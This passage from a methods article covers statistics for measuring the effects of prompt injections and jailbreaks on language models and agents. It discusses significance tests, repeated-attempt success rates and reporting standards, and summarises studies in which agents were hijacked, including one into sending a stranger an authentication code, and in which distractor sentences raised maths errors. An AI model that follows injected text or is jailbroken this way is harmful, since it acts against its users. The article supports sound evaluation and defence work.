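### Sign-flip tests and McNemar's test

A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution. If the injection has no effect on any task, the labels "clean" and "injected" are interchangeable, so a task is as likely to show a loss of −2 as a loss of 2. The sign-flip version of the test reverses the signs of the task losses in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

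Ten tasks in Case A have a nonzero loss, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. Eight of them give a total of 12 or more, and eight give −12 or less, so the p-value is 16/1,024, or 0.016. Only three tasks changed in Case B, so there are eight combinations. Two of these are as extreme as the data, so the p-value is 0.25.

With three changed tasks, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however badly the tasks fail. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six changed tasks, all in the same direction. The test is therefore poor at detecting an injection that badly degrades only a few tasks. But it is safer than shuffling individual runs because it counts each task as one observation, even if a provider cached one bad answer and returned it five times.

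McNemar's test is the usual choice for studies with a single run per condition. Suppose four of the 20 tasks succeed without the injection and fail with it, one does the opposite, and 15 have the same result both times. The test ignores the 15 and calculates how often five coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1. This happens 37.5% of the time, so a loss of 15 points could easily be chance. Even a split of 5 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.06. Chandrahas's library uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 tasks change and an approximation when more do.

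McNemar's test gives a misleading p-value for repeated runs of the same tasks because it treats every pair of runs as independent. Matching each clean run in Case B with an injected run of the same task gives 100 pairs. The outcome differs in 12 of them, with the injected run worse each time, so the p-value would be 0.0005. But ten of those 12 differences come from just two tasks, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about tasks in general.

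### Testing whether outputs changed, without scoring them

Some researchers apply the shuffling idea to the outputs themselves. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It tests whether an edit to a prompt changes the range of answers that the model gives, and it needs no correct answers or human labels. For one task with five runs per condition, it works as follows:

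1. The tester collects five outputs for the original prompt and five for the edited one.
2. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester calculates how similar the outputs are in pairs. This gives ten similarities between clean outputs and 25 between a clean and an injected output.
3. The tester measures how far apart these two sets of similarities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
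4. The tester pools the ten outputs, splits them at random into two groups of five, and recalculates the divergence many times. The p-value is the share of these divergences that are at least as large as the real one, with one added to the top and bottom of the fraction.

The fourth step shuffles the outputs. An earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarities instead. The method changed because each output contributes to several similarities, so one odd answer changes many of them together, and shuffling them separately breaks that connection.

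In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put role instructions before a healthcare question. Instructions such as "Act as a comedian" significantly changed GPT-4's answers, while instructions to act as a doctor or nurse did not. The medical roles did change the answers of several smaller models, which the researchers interpret as a lack of robustness.

None of these results measure the quality of the outputs. GPT-4 acting as a comedian may have given the same medical advice in a sillier tone. Conversely, "Jessica is 24" and "Jessica is 26" would probably have very similar embeddings, although only the first correctly answers the arithmetic problem from Shi and colleagues. Like the flip rate, the divergence doesn't show whether the outputs got better or worse. Rauba and colleagues say that the test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores, and they found that its results depend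 on the choice of embedding model.

The size of the divergence is also hard to interpret. A value of 0.28 was significant for GPT-4 in one comparison but not for Mistral-7B in another, since small samples from the same distribution also diverge somewhat. With five runs per condition, there are only 252 ways to split the ten outputs into two groups of five, so the p-value can't be much below 0.004. A team that tested all 20 tasks separately and applied the strictest correction for multiple tests would need a p-value below 0.0025, which no task could reach.

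The method can still be a low-effort way to find tasks whose outputs deserve a closer look. The team then has to score those outputs to estimate quality loss.

### When the normal approximation fails

The usual multiplier of 1.96 on the standard error relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

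In one simulation study, researchers drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often different confidence intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When the questions came in clusters, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct intervals in small samples.

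The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points seems too small to call "fairly catastrophic", as Bowyer and colleagues do, but the problem becomes serious with smaller samples and extreme results. If an agent solves all 20 clean tasks in one run each, the normal method gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

They recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that a significance test wouldn't reject, using the standard error that each candidate rate would produce. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every rate is equally plausible and updates on the data, which gives 84% to 99.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 83% to 100%, is safe but usually wider than it needs to be.

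The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. The Wilson interval also did well without this advantage, so the recommendation doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

Miller advises using the central limit theorem, but has larger tests in mind and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. This advice therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the warning from Bowyer and colleagues, which is more relevant to red teams that test agents because they rarely have that many questions.

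These alternatives apply to a single success rate. For an average loss across tasks, the t distribution accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation, but it doesn't correct for a lopsided distribution like the one in Case B. Suppose an injection completely ruins 10% of all tasks and leaves the others untouched, so the true loss is 10 points. A random sample of 20 tasks contains no ruined task 12% of the time, in which case the interval is a single point at zero. Overall, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true loss in only about 88% of studies.

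When losses are this uneven, it helps to report the number of tasks that failed completely as well as the average loss. In Case B, two of 20 tasks failed completely, a share with a Wilson interval of 3% to 30%. This describes the result better than a loss of "12 points, plus or minus 15", because it shows that the injection has no effect on most tasks but makes a few fail completely.

### Hierarchical models

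A hierarchical model describes runs and tasks together. The one Bowyer and colleagues used to generate their clustered data has an overall success rate, a rate for each cluster that varies around it, and individual answers that succeed or fail at their cluster's rate. For quality loss, each task needs two such quantities, its clean success rate and how much the injection lowers it.

Fitting the model produces an estimate for each task as well as for the average. The estimates for single tasks move towards the average because extreme results from five runs are partly luck. In Case A, the losses have a variance of 0.035 between tasks. If 0.028 of this comes from variation between runs, only about a fifth of the variance reflects real differences between tasks. The worst task lost three successes out of five, an apparent loss of 60 points. The average loss is 12 points, 48 less than that, so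 the task's estimated loss would be about 12 + 0.21 × 48, or 22 points. The raw figures would mislead a team that wants to know which tasks are most vulnerable.

Hierarchical models also handle unequal numbers of runs per task and studies with several injections or language models. The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate depends on data from the other tasks.

Their weakness is that someone has to choose how losses vary between tasks. A common choice is a normal distribution. Fitted to Case B, it would have a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of about 31, which implies that the injection improves more than a third of tasks, although it improved none of the 20. A model in which most tasks lose nothing and a few lose everything would fit much better, but its estimate of how common fragile tasks are would still be based on two or three of them. With so little data, the prior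 (the assumptions made before seeing the data) can largely determine the width of the interval. The team should therefore fit the model with several reasonable priors and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Injections that repeat one another

The 20 tasks discussed so far share a single injection. The same problem arises in studies that use many different injections, because those injections can be as closely related as runs of one task. A study of training agents against injections shows how far the number of attacks can differ from the amount of information in them.

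*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write injections and collect the ones that work. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of the cases and collected 4,282.

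The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to resist each collection, and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither had seen. Each copy's score was its hijacking rate under the attack that worked best against it. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, at 47.5% against 27.5%. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is 19 hijacked tasks against 11.

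He and colleagues suspect that both collections contain thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. To test this, they had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a short list of strategies. A second model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks from outside the collection. If the programs had kept finding relevant new strategies, the grade would have kept rising. For RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.2, and for PISmith it stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine measurements.

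The researchers haven't checked the grading model against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence. But even if their explanation is only partly right, a team that tests a thousand rewordings of one injection learns a lot about that injection and little about others. Claims about injections in general require clustering the results by strategy, just as claims about tasks in general require clustering them by task.

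With only 40 cases, the comparison of 19 with 11 also establishes little. He and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for it. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.065 and a 95% interval for the difference from −1 to 41 percentage points.

Both copies faced the same 40 cases, so McNemar's test would be better, but it requires knowing which cases each copy failed, and the paper gives only the totals. If the 11 cases one copy failed were all among the 19 the other failed, the split would be 8 to 0 and the p-value 0.008. If the two sets didn't overlap, the split would be 19 to 11 and the p-value 0.20.

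Even that range assumes that the 40 cases are independent, but the list in the paper's appendix shows that they aren't. All ten Slack cases share one attacker goal, as do seven of the ten travel cases, and five of the ten banking cases share one user task. The 40 cases have only 17 different attacker goals. If one copy happened to resist the Slack goal and the other didn't, that alone could produce a difference of eight cases.

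A standard formula shows the cost. If goal $g$ appears in $m_g$ of the $n$ cases, and results for the same goal have a correlation of $\rho$, the precision of a hijacking rate is about the same as with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\left(\dfrac{\sum_g m_g^2}{n}-1\right)}$$

independent cases. Here $\sum_g m_g^2$ is 196. A correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, would reduce the 40 cases to the equivalent of about 18. Allowing for the repeated user tasks as well would reduce the number further.

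The cases weren't a random sample either. He and colleagues chose cases in which simpler attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B, and they describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole. The published figures also don't show how much the rates would vary if they retrained each copy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with another training method. The larger collection gave the worse defence in three of the four settings, but three of the four differences were only one or two cases. If chance alone decided each setting, the larger collection would do worse in at least three of them 31% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that more attacks produce a worse defence. The paper's main claim is only that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, and the results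 fit that claim well.

### Testing a claim of "no effect"

An equivalence test can support a claim of no effect, which a large p-value can't. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the smallest loss that would matter in practice. If the margin is 5 points, the team tests two hypotheses separately: that the true loss is at least 5 points, and that the true gain is at least 5 points. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. This gives the same answer as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5.

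Suppose the measured loss from a harmless control text on the same 20 tasks is 1 point, with a standard error of 4.2. The 90% interval runs from −6 to 8 points, so the data don't rule out a loss that the team considers important. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.8, which isn't enough to conclude that the text had no effect. To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true loss is zero, the team would need a standard error of about 1.7 points. With losses as variable as those in Case A, that takes about 120 tasks.

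If an improvement wouldn't matter, the team needs only the first of the two tests, which requires the upper end of the interval to be below 5 points. The team still has to justify the margin. If it picks 15 points after seeing an interval that ends at 14, it hasn't shown that the degradation is negligible.

Equivalence tests are also unreliable when the standard error is. If none of the 20 tasks loses a single success, the standard error is zero and the test passes with any margin. Yet an injection that ruined 14% of all tasks would leave a random sample of 20 unaffected about 5% of the time, so the data can't safely exclude a loss of nearly 14 points.

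The same problem affects claims that a defence preserves quality. He and colleagues report that their complete training method, which adds more varied attacks and a different way of training the agent, keeps performance on clean tasks close to that of the original models. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models they trained, solved 49 of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks before the training and 48 after, with one run per task. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for the change in its solve rate runs from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 9, which wouldn't pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The evidence is better across all four models, which together solved 239 clean tasks before the training and 241 after, although each model was tested on the same 97 tasks, so there weren't 388 different ones.

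## Worst cases, repeated attempts and selected results

Quality loss, as defined so far, is an average over runs, so it measures how often a user will get a bad answer. Many red teams instead report the at-least-one-of-K rate, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of K runs fails or at least one of K attacks succeeds.

### How failures accumulate

If each run of a task fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all K runs succeed with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

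$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose clean runs fail 5% of the time and injected runs 8% (differences calculated before rounding):

| Runs per task (K) | Clean | Injected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 57% | 16 points |
| 50 | 92% | 98% | 6 points |

The injection is equally harmful in every row. The difference between the two rates peaks at about 18 points when K is 15, then shrinks because both approach 100%. A tester who picks K after seeing the results can make the same injection look five times worse or barely harmful.

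The clean and injected conditions need the same K. Comparing one clean run per task with ten injected runs would give 5% against 57%. Even if the injection had no effect, the comparison would give 5% against 40%, and the whole 35-point gap would come from the counting rule.

Estimating the rate takes at least K runs per task in each condition. If $c$ of a task's $n$ runs fail, an unbiased estimate for that task is

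$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of K runs that include at least one failure. With one failure in 20 runs and K = 10, it is 50%. Putting the observed 5% failure rate into the first formula gives 40%, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

### Tasks with different failure rates

The first formula works for one task at a time and can be badly wrong when applied to an average over tasks. Suppose 5% of clean runs fail, but all the failures come from a tenth of the tasks, which fail half the time. Over ten runs each, those tasks will almost always fail at least once and the others never will, so the at-least-one-of-10 rate is about 10%. Applying the formula to the 5% average would give about 40%. For a given average, the rate is highest when all tasks are equally likely to fail.

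*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, on an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff tested the agent with five attacker goals, such as sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code. The average hijacking rate rose from 57% for single attempts to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

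If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The remaining 20% of cases must have been much harder. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 93% of the time, so most of those cases probably had a lower chance than that.

### What a single success is worth

The argument for counting repeated attempts is that an attacker often needs to succeed only once. Selvi's *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (2024) shows an injection that fails on one attempt and works when the tester sends the same text again. If an injection works 8% of the time, a tester who tries it once will miss it 92% of the time. CAISI also considers repeated attempts more realistic where an attacker can keep trying at little cost.

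Ordinary failures also accumulate over repeated runs, and how much this matters depends on what the study counts. An agent almost never sends a stranger an authentication code by accident, so the clean rate for that kind of hijacking is close to zero at any K, and the attack accounts for nearly all of the at-least-one rate. But models do get sums wrong without an attack, so a tester can learn almost nothing about the injection from a single wrong answer in 50 injected runs unless they also know how often 50 clean runs contain one.

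A large K can also hide the differences between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so counting the models with at least one success doesn't distinguish between them. The number of successes per model differed sharply and is more useful to someone choosing a model, though it partly reflects where the contestants chose to put their effort.

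Reports use "attack success rate" for different counts. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as a percentage of attacks, while Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually give the share of goals achieved. If a team makes ten attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds ten times, 10% of its attacks succeeded. It achieved 100% of its goals if each goal had one success, but only 10% if all the successes were on the same goal.

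### Plain repetition as a baseline

Different counting rules can change which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure came from picking the most promising of 392 outputs per request, and the 31% figure from a single output. A request with a 1% chance of success per output would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 outputs.

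They then measured the effect of repetition alone. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests and drew 49 outputs per request under each of about fifty sampling settings, including several temperatures. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 outputs succeeded rose with temperature.

This happened because raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests but moved others from practically no chance to a small one. A request whose success rate rises from 0% to 3% adds little to the average, but its chance of at least one success in 49 outputs rises from zero to 78%. A request whose success rate falls from 100% to 50% lowers the average a lot but will still succeed at least once.

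In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model, also with about 50 tries per request, and less than 60% for most of the others. That study's baseline without a jailbreak was 31%, but it used only one output per request.

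The 83% isn't a good measure of how dangerous the model is. The two studies used different judges, and a judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it will flag at least one of 50 on about 40% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test. Their main point still holds, which is that a jailbreak measured over K tries has to beat K tries of the plain request.

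### CatAttack

The same problem affects a well-known result on irrelevant text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a method they call CatAttack to search for sentences that make reasoning models fail at maths, whatever the problem. They settled on three: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. DeepSeek R1's error rate on 225 problems tripled, from 1.5% with nothing added to a combined 4.5% with the sentences.

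The combined figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail with injection and one in the baseline. Three independent clean runs at a 1.5% error rate would include at least one error on $1-0.985^3$, or 4.4%, of the problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the reported rates are 8.0% with the sentences and about 2.8% without. Three independent clean runs at the 2.8% rate would give 8.2%.

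That doesn't show that the sentences are harmless. The 4.4% figure holds only if errors are equally likely on every problem. If the model fails the same few problems each time, the share it fails at least once in three clean runs will be little more than 1.5%. Some problems do seem to go wrong repeatedly. R1's error rates for the three separate sentences would combine to about 6.9% if the errors were independent, but the reported figure is 4.5%. The fair baseline is between 1.5% and 4.4%. Rajeev and colleagues ran each clean problem several times (six in one passage, ten in another), so they could have calculated it, but they don't report it.

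The results for single sentences compare one chance with one chance. R1's error rate was 1.7 times the baseline with the first sentence, unchanged with the second, and doubled with the third. If the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples, the remark about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. The abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Even R1's largest increase, from 1.5% to 3%, is only three or four extra problems out of 225, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. (These figures are from the first version, of March 2025. Rajeev and colleagues published a revision that July.)

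An earlier stage of the work lacked a clean comparison. The researchers took 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, had solved, and tried up to 20 altered versions of each, stopping when the model got one wrong. The model failed on 574 problems (35%). Even if the alterations had no effect, a model with an independent 2% chance of error per attempt would fail at least once in 20 attempts 33% of the time. Some alterations also changed the meaning of the problem. A manual check found that only 60% of the altered problems that later misled R1 still meant the same as the original.

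### The worst of twenty harmless injections

Repetition also creates false effects when the experimenter chooses which result to report. Suppose a team tests 20 injections that have no effect, with 100 runs each. The true success rate is 80% throughout, so each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 such measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the "worst" injection will score about 72.5%, an apparent loss of 7.5 points.

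The expected worst score among harmless injections falls as more injections are tested and rises as each one is run more often. The worst of 100 harmless injections would average 70%. With 1,000 runs each, the worst of 20 would average 77.6%.

Usually some injections are more harmful than others, so the worst result reflects both real harm and bad luck. If the true success rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 4, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5, because the variances add ($3^2+4^2=5^2$). The worst of 20 injections will then have a measured rate of about 71%. Only 9/25 of its distance from the average is real, so its true rate is probably around 77%.

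"The best attack out of 20" can also mean two things. A team may report the success rate of the single most successful injection, or it may count a task as a success if any of the 20 injections works on it. If there are 20 tasks and each injection works only on a different one, the first method gives 5% and the second gives 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found published papers using "Top-1" for both.

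One remedy is to select the control text the same way as the injection. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) compares the added text that lowered a classifier's accuracy the most with the most damaging of 256 random texts. Similarly, a team that reports the worst of 20 injections can compare it with the worst of 20 control texts, running every text the same number of times.

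### Corrections for multiple comparisons

At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly finds an effect for one harmless injection in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. (It is somewhat lower if all the injections share the same clean runs, because the tests are then related.)

For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 20, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but detects more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

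The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5% of the reported findings will be false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0025, and keeps that finding and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.02, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Without a correction, four injections appear harmful. Bonferroni and Holm keep one of them, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

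The weaker guarantee suits a first search for injections worth studying, and the stricter one suits a public claim that a particular injection does harm. The stricter guarantee requires more data, since keeping 80% power with a threshold of 0.0025 takes about 1.9 times as many tasks as with 0.05.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every test the team ran, including those it didn't report. Testing five injections at two temperatures with two judges makes 20 comparisons. The correction changes only which results count as significant. The estimated loss for the worst injection is still an overestimate, however strict the threshold.

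### Stopping when an effect appears

Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far is another form of selection. Suppose a team tests 20 tasks, finds no significant effect, adds 20 more, and tests again, intending to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the injection has no effect and the team tests up to ten times at equal intervals, the chance of a false finding is about 19%. With no limit on the number of tests, a false finding is eventually certain.

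The simplest protection is to fix the number of tasks and runs in advance. A team that wants the option to stop early can decide beforehand when to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%.

Stopping early also distorts success rates. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and the tester repeats it until it works, then divides one success by the number of attempts. Sometimes it works on the first try, which gives 100%. Over many such searches, the average of these rates would be about 16%, because

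$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts needed. To estimate how often the attack works, the tester needs a fixed number of new attempts.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Even a team that tests one injection once can overestimate the harm if people pay attention only to significant results. In the earlier example, the true loss is 3 points and the standard error is 2.7, which gives a study about 20% power. An estimate must exceed 5.3 points to be significant, so every significant estimate of harm is at least 75% too large, and the average one is 6.8 points.

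With 80% power, the average significant estimate would be about 3.4 points, which is close to the true value. A surprisingly large loss from a small study is therefore a reason to repeat the study with a sample large enough to detect a loss well below the published one. Planning around an exaggerated figure would make the second study too small as well.

### Confirming a result on fresh runs and tasks

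A team can avoid most of these problems by searching freely, picking one injection, and then measuring it again with new runs. In the example of 20 harmless injections, the one that scored 72.5% would average 80% in the new runs. The usual threshold of 0.05 applies again because there is only one injection and one planned test.

Repeating the same tasks in new runs corrects for chance, but the injection may have scored highest because it suits those particular tasks, so the team should also test it on new ones. CAISI did this with attacks it developed with the UK AI Security Institute. The red team designed the attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack had a hijacking rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. If CAISI picked the strongest attack by its results on the test tasks, the 81% is a little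 too high, but selection can't account for a gap of 70 points. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings.

In CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues also tested their three final sentences on a new sample of problems, so choosing those sentences shouldn't have inflated the results much. The mismatched baseline is the more serious weakness.

The clean baseline has to come from new runs, separate from those used to select the tasks. Researchers often keep only the tasks that the model solved in a first clean run, so that any harm from the injection can show up as a lower score. If the model solves each task 80% of the time, its score on the selected runs is 100% by construction. With a harmless injection, it would score 80% on the same tasks, and the study would report a loss of 20 points. Running the selected tasks again without the injection would also give 80%, so the measured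 loss would be zero.

### After zero failures

Some tests end with no failures at all. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the data are still compatible with a small failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of $n$ successes would happen only 5% of the time, so $(1-p)^n=0.05$. For large $n$ this gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred runs without a failure put the bound at about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs.

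A low upper bound on the failure rate may offer little assurance against repeated attempts. After 300 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, and at that rate 100 further attempts would include at least one failure 63% of the time.

A team that runs 20 tasks 50 times each and sees no failures can put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the average failure rate of those tasks, but up to 14% of other tasks could still be vulnerable. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/$n$ to 3/(0.8$n$), which is 1.25% after 300 runs. The bound applies only to the injections the team tried, and an attacker could write different ones.

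Ordinary sampling is impractical for measuring very rare failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Showing by testing that a failure is that rare would take between 300,000 and 3 billion runs without a failure. Yet a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will happen about ten times in a million uses, so developers of a widely used product can't ignore it.

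The method expresses a tiny probability as the product of larger ones. A chance of one in a million, for example, is the product of six chances of one in ten. The program starts with a large set of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, generates new states similar to the ones it kept, and repeats. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round estimates the probability.

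Parulekar and Liu compared the new method with earlier ones on models of one, two and four layers. Methods that search for inputs causing the rare output often found none and estimated the probability as zero. An earlier method that also works on internal states avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Which method was better depended on whether an underestimate counted as worse than an overestimate. When both errors counted about equally, the new method was clearly better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third.

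These experiments are far from red-team practice. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular next token, which is much easier to define than a poor summary or a hijacked agent. The method needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial services don't provide. It also relies on an approximation of how those states are distributed, and an error there would bias the estimate. Finally, its probabilities refer to a stated distribution of ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker deliberately chooses unusual ones.

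## What a report of the results should contain

Readers can spot the mismatched baseline in CatAttack because Rajeev and colleagues explained how they counted errors. If CatAttack had given only the two error rates, readers would have had no reason to doubt the comparison. Several organisations have published advice on what evaluators should report, but most of it concerns ordinary benchmarks, so a red team that tests injections has to add to it.

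### Existing standards

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, an initial draft of voluntary practices for benchmark testing. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item, and lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers say they think this is too weak and want reports to include each task's variance between runs. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its operator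 can work around them, but not if it fails different tasks each time.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) followed in February. It covers methods and sets no requirements. It argues that evaluators should disclose their statistical assumptions and state whether a score describes only the questions tested or a wider population of similar ones. This choice can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on the tested questions but not in the wider population.

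NIST's analysis of 22 models also shows that scores with similar averages can vary in different ways. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question repeatedly, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

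*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside organisations that test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published it in July. The guide recommends running each item several times, documenting how the scores were combined, reporting uncertainty, checking model judges against human judgements and keeping full logs. It doesn't cover red-team tests, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. It links to the draft of AI 800-2, which suggests that NIST hadn't finished the final version by then.

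*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The checklist includes the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and whether anyone compared an automated judge with human judges or other automated ones. Companies should also state what result would have contradicted their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. STREAM applies only to reporting, so a company could satisfy it with a badly designed test.

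The advice closest to injection testing comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who make four recommendations to red teams that compare attack success rates:

1. Define what the test measures.
2. Compare only quantities that mean the same thing.
3. Check that the "harmful" requests really are harmful.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

For the first, they suggest a probabilistic threat model, which specifies what counts as success, what population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. In an injection study, these would be the definition of a good output, the population of tasks, and the places where an outsider can put text into the model's input. The recommendations concern validity, so they don't set a number of runs or require an interval.

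None of this advice is binding. The International Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but signing the Code is voluntary. A company that hires a red team can still write any of these standards into the contract.

Neither the STREAM checklist nor the network's guide covers a control text matched to an injection, the number of injections tried, or the rule for stopping. The guide does have evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, which is close to reporting the number of injections. It also has them adjust prompts on one set of items and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. A team that searches for a damaging injection before measuring its effect could split its tasks the same way.

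### How complete published results are

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

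Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers could rarely compare a figure with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The records come from a community repository and automated extraction, so the original papers may contain some of the missing details. The survey counts settings and documentation, but not confidence intervals or significance tests.

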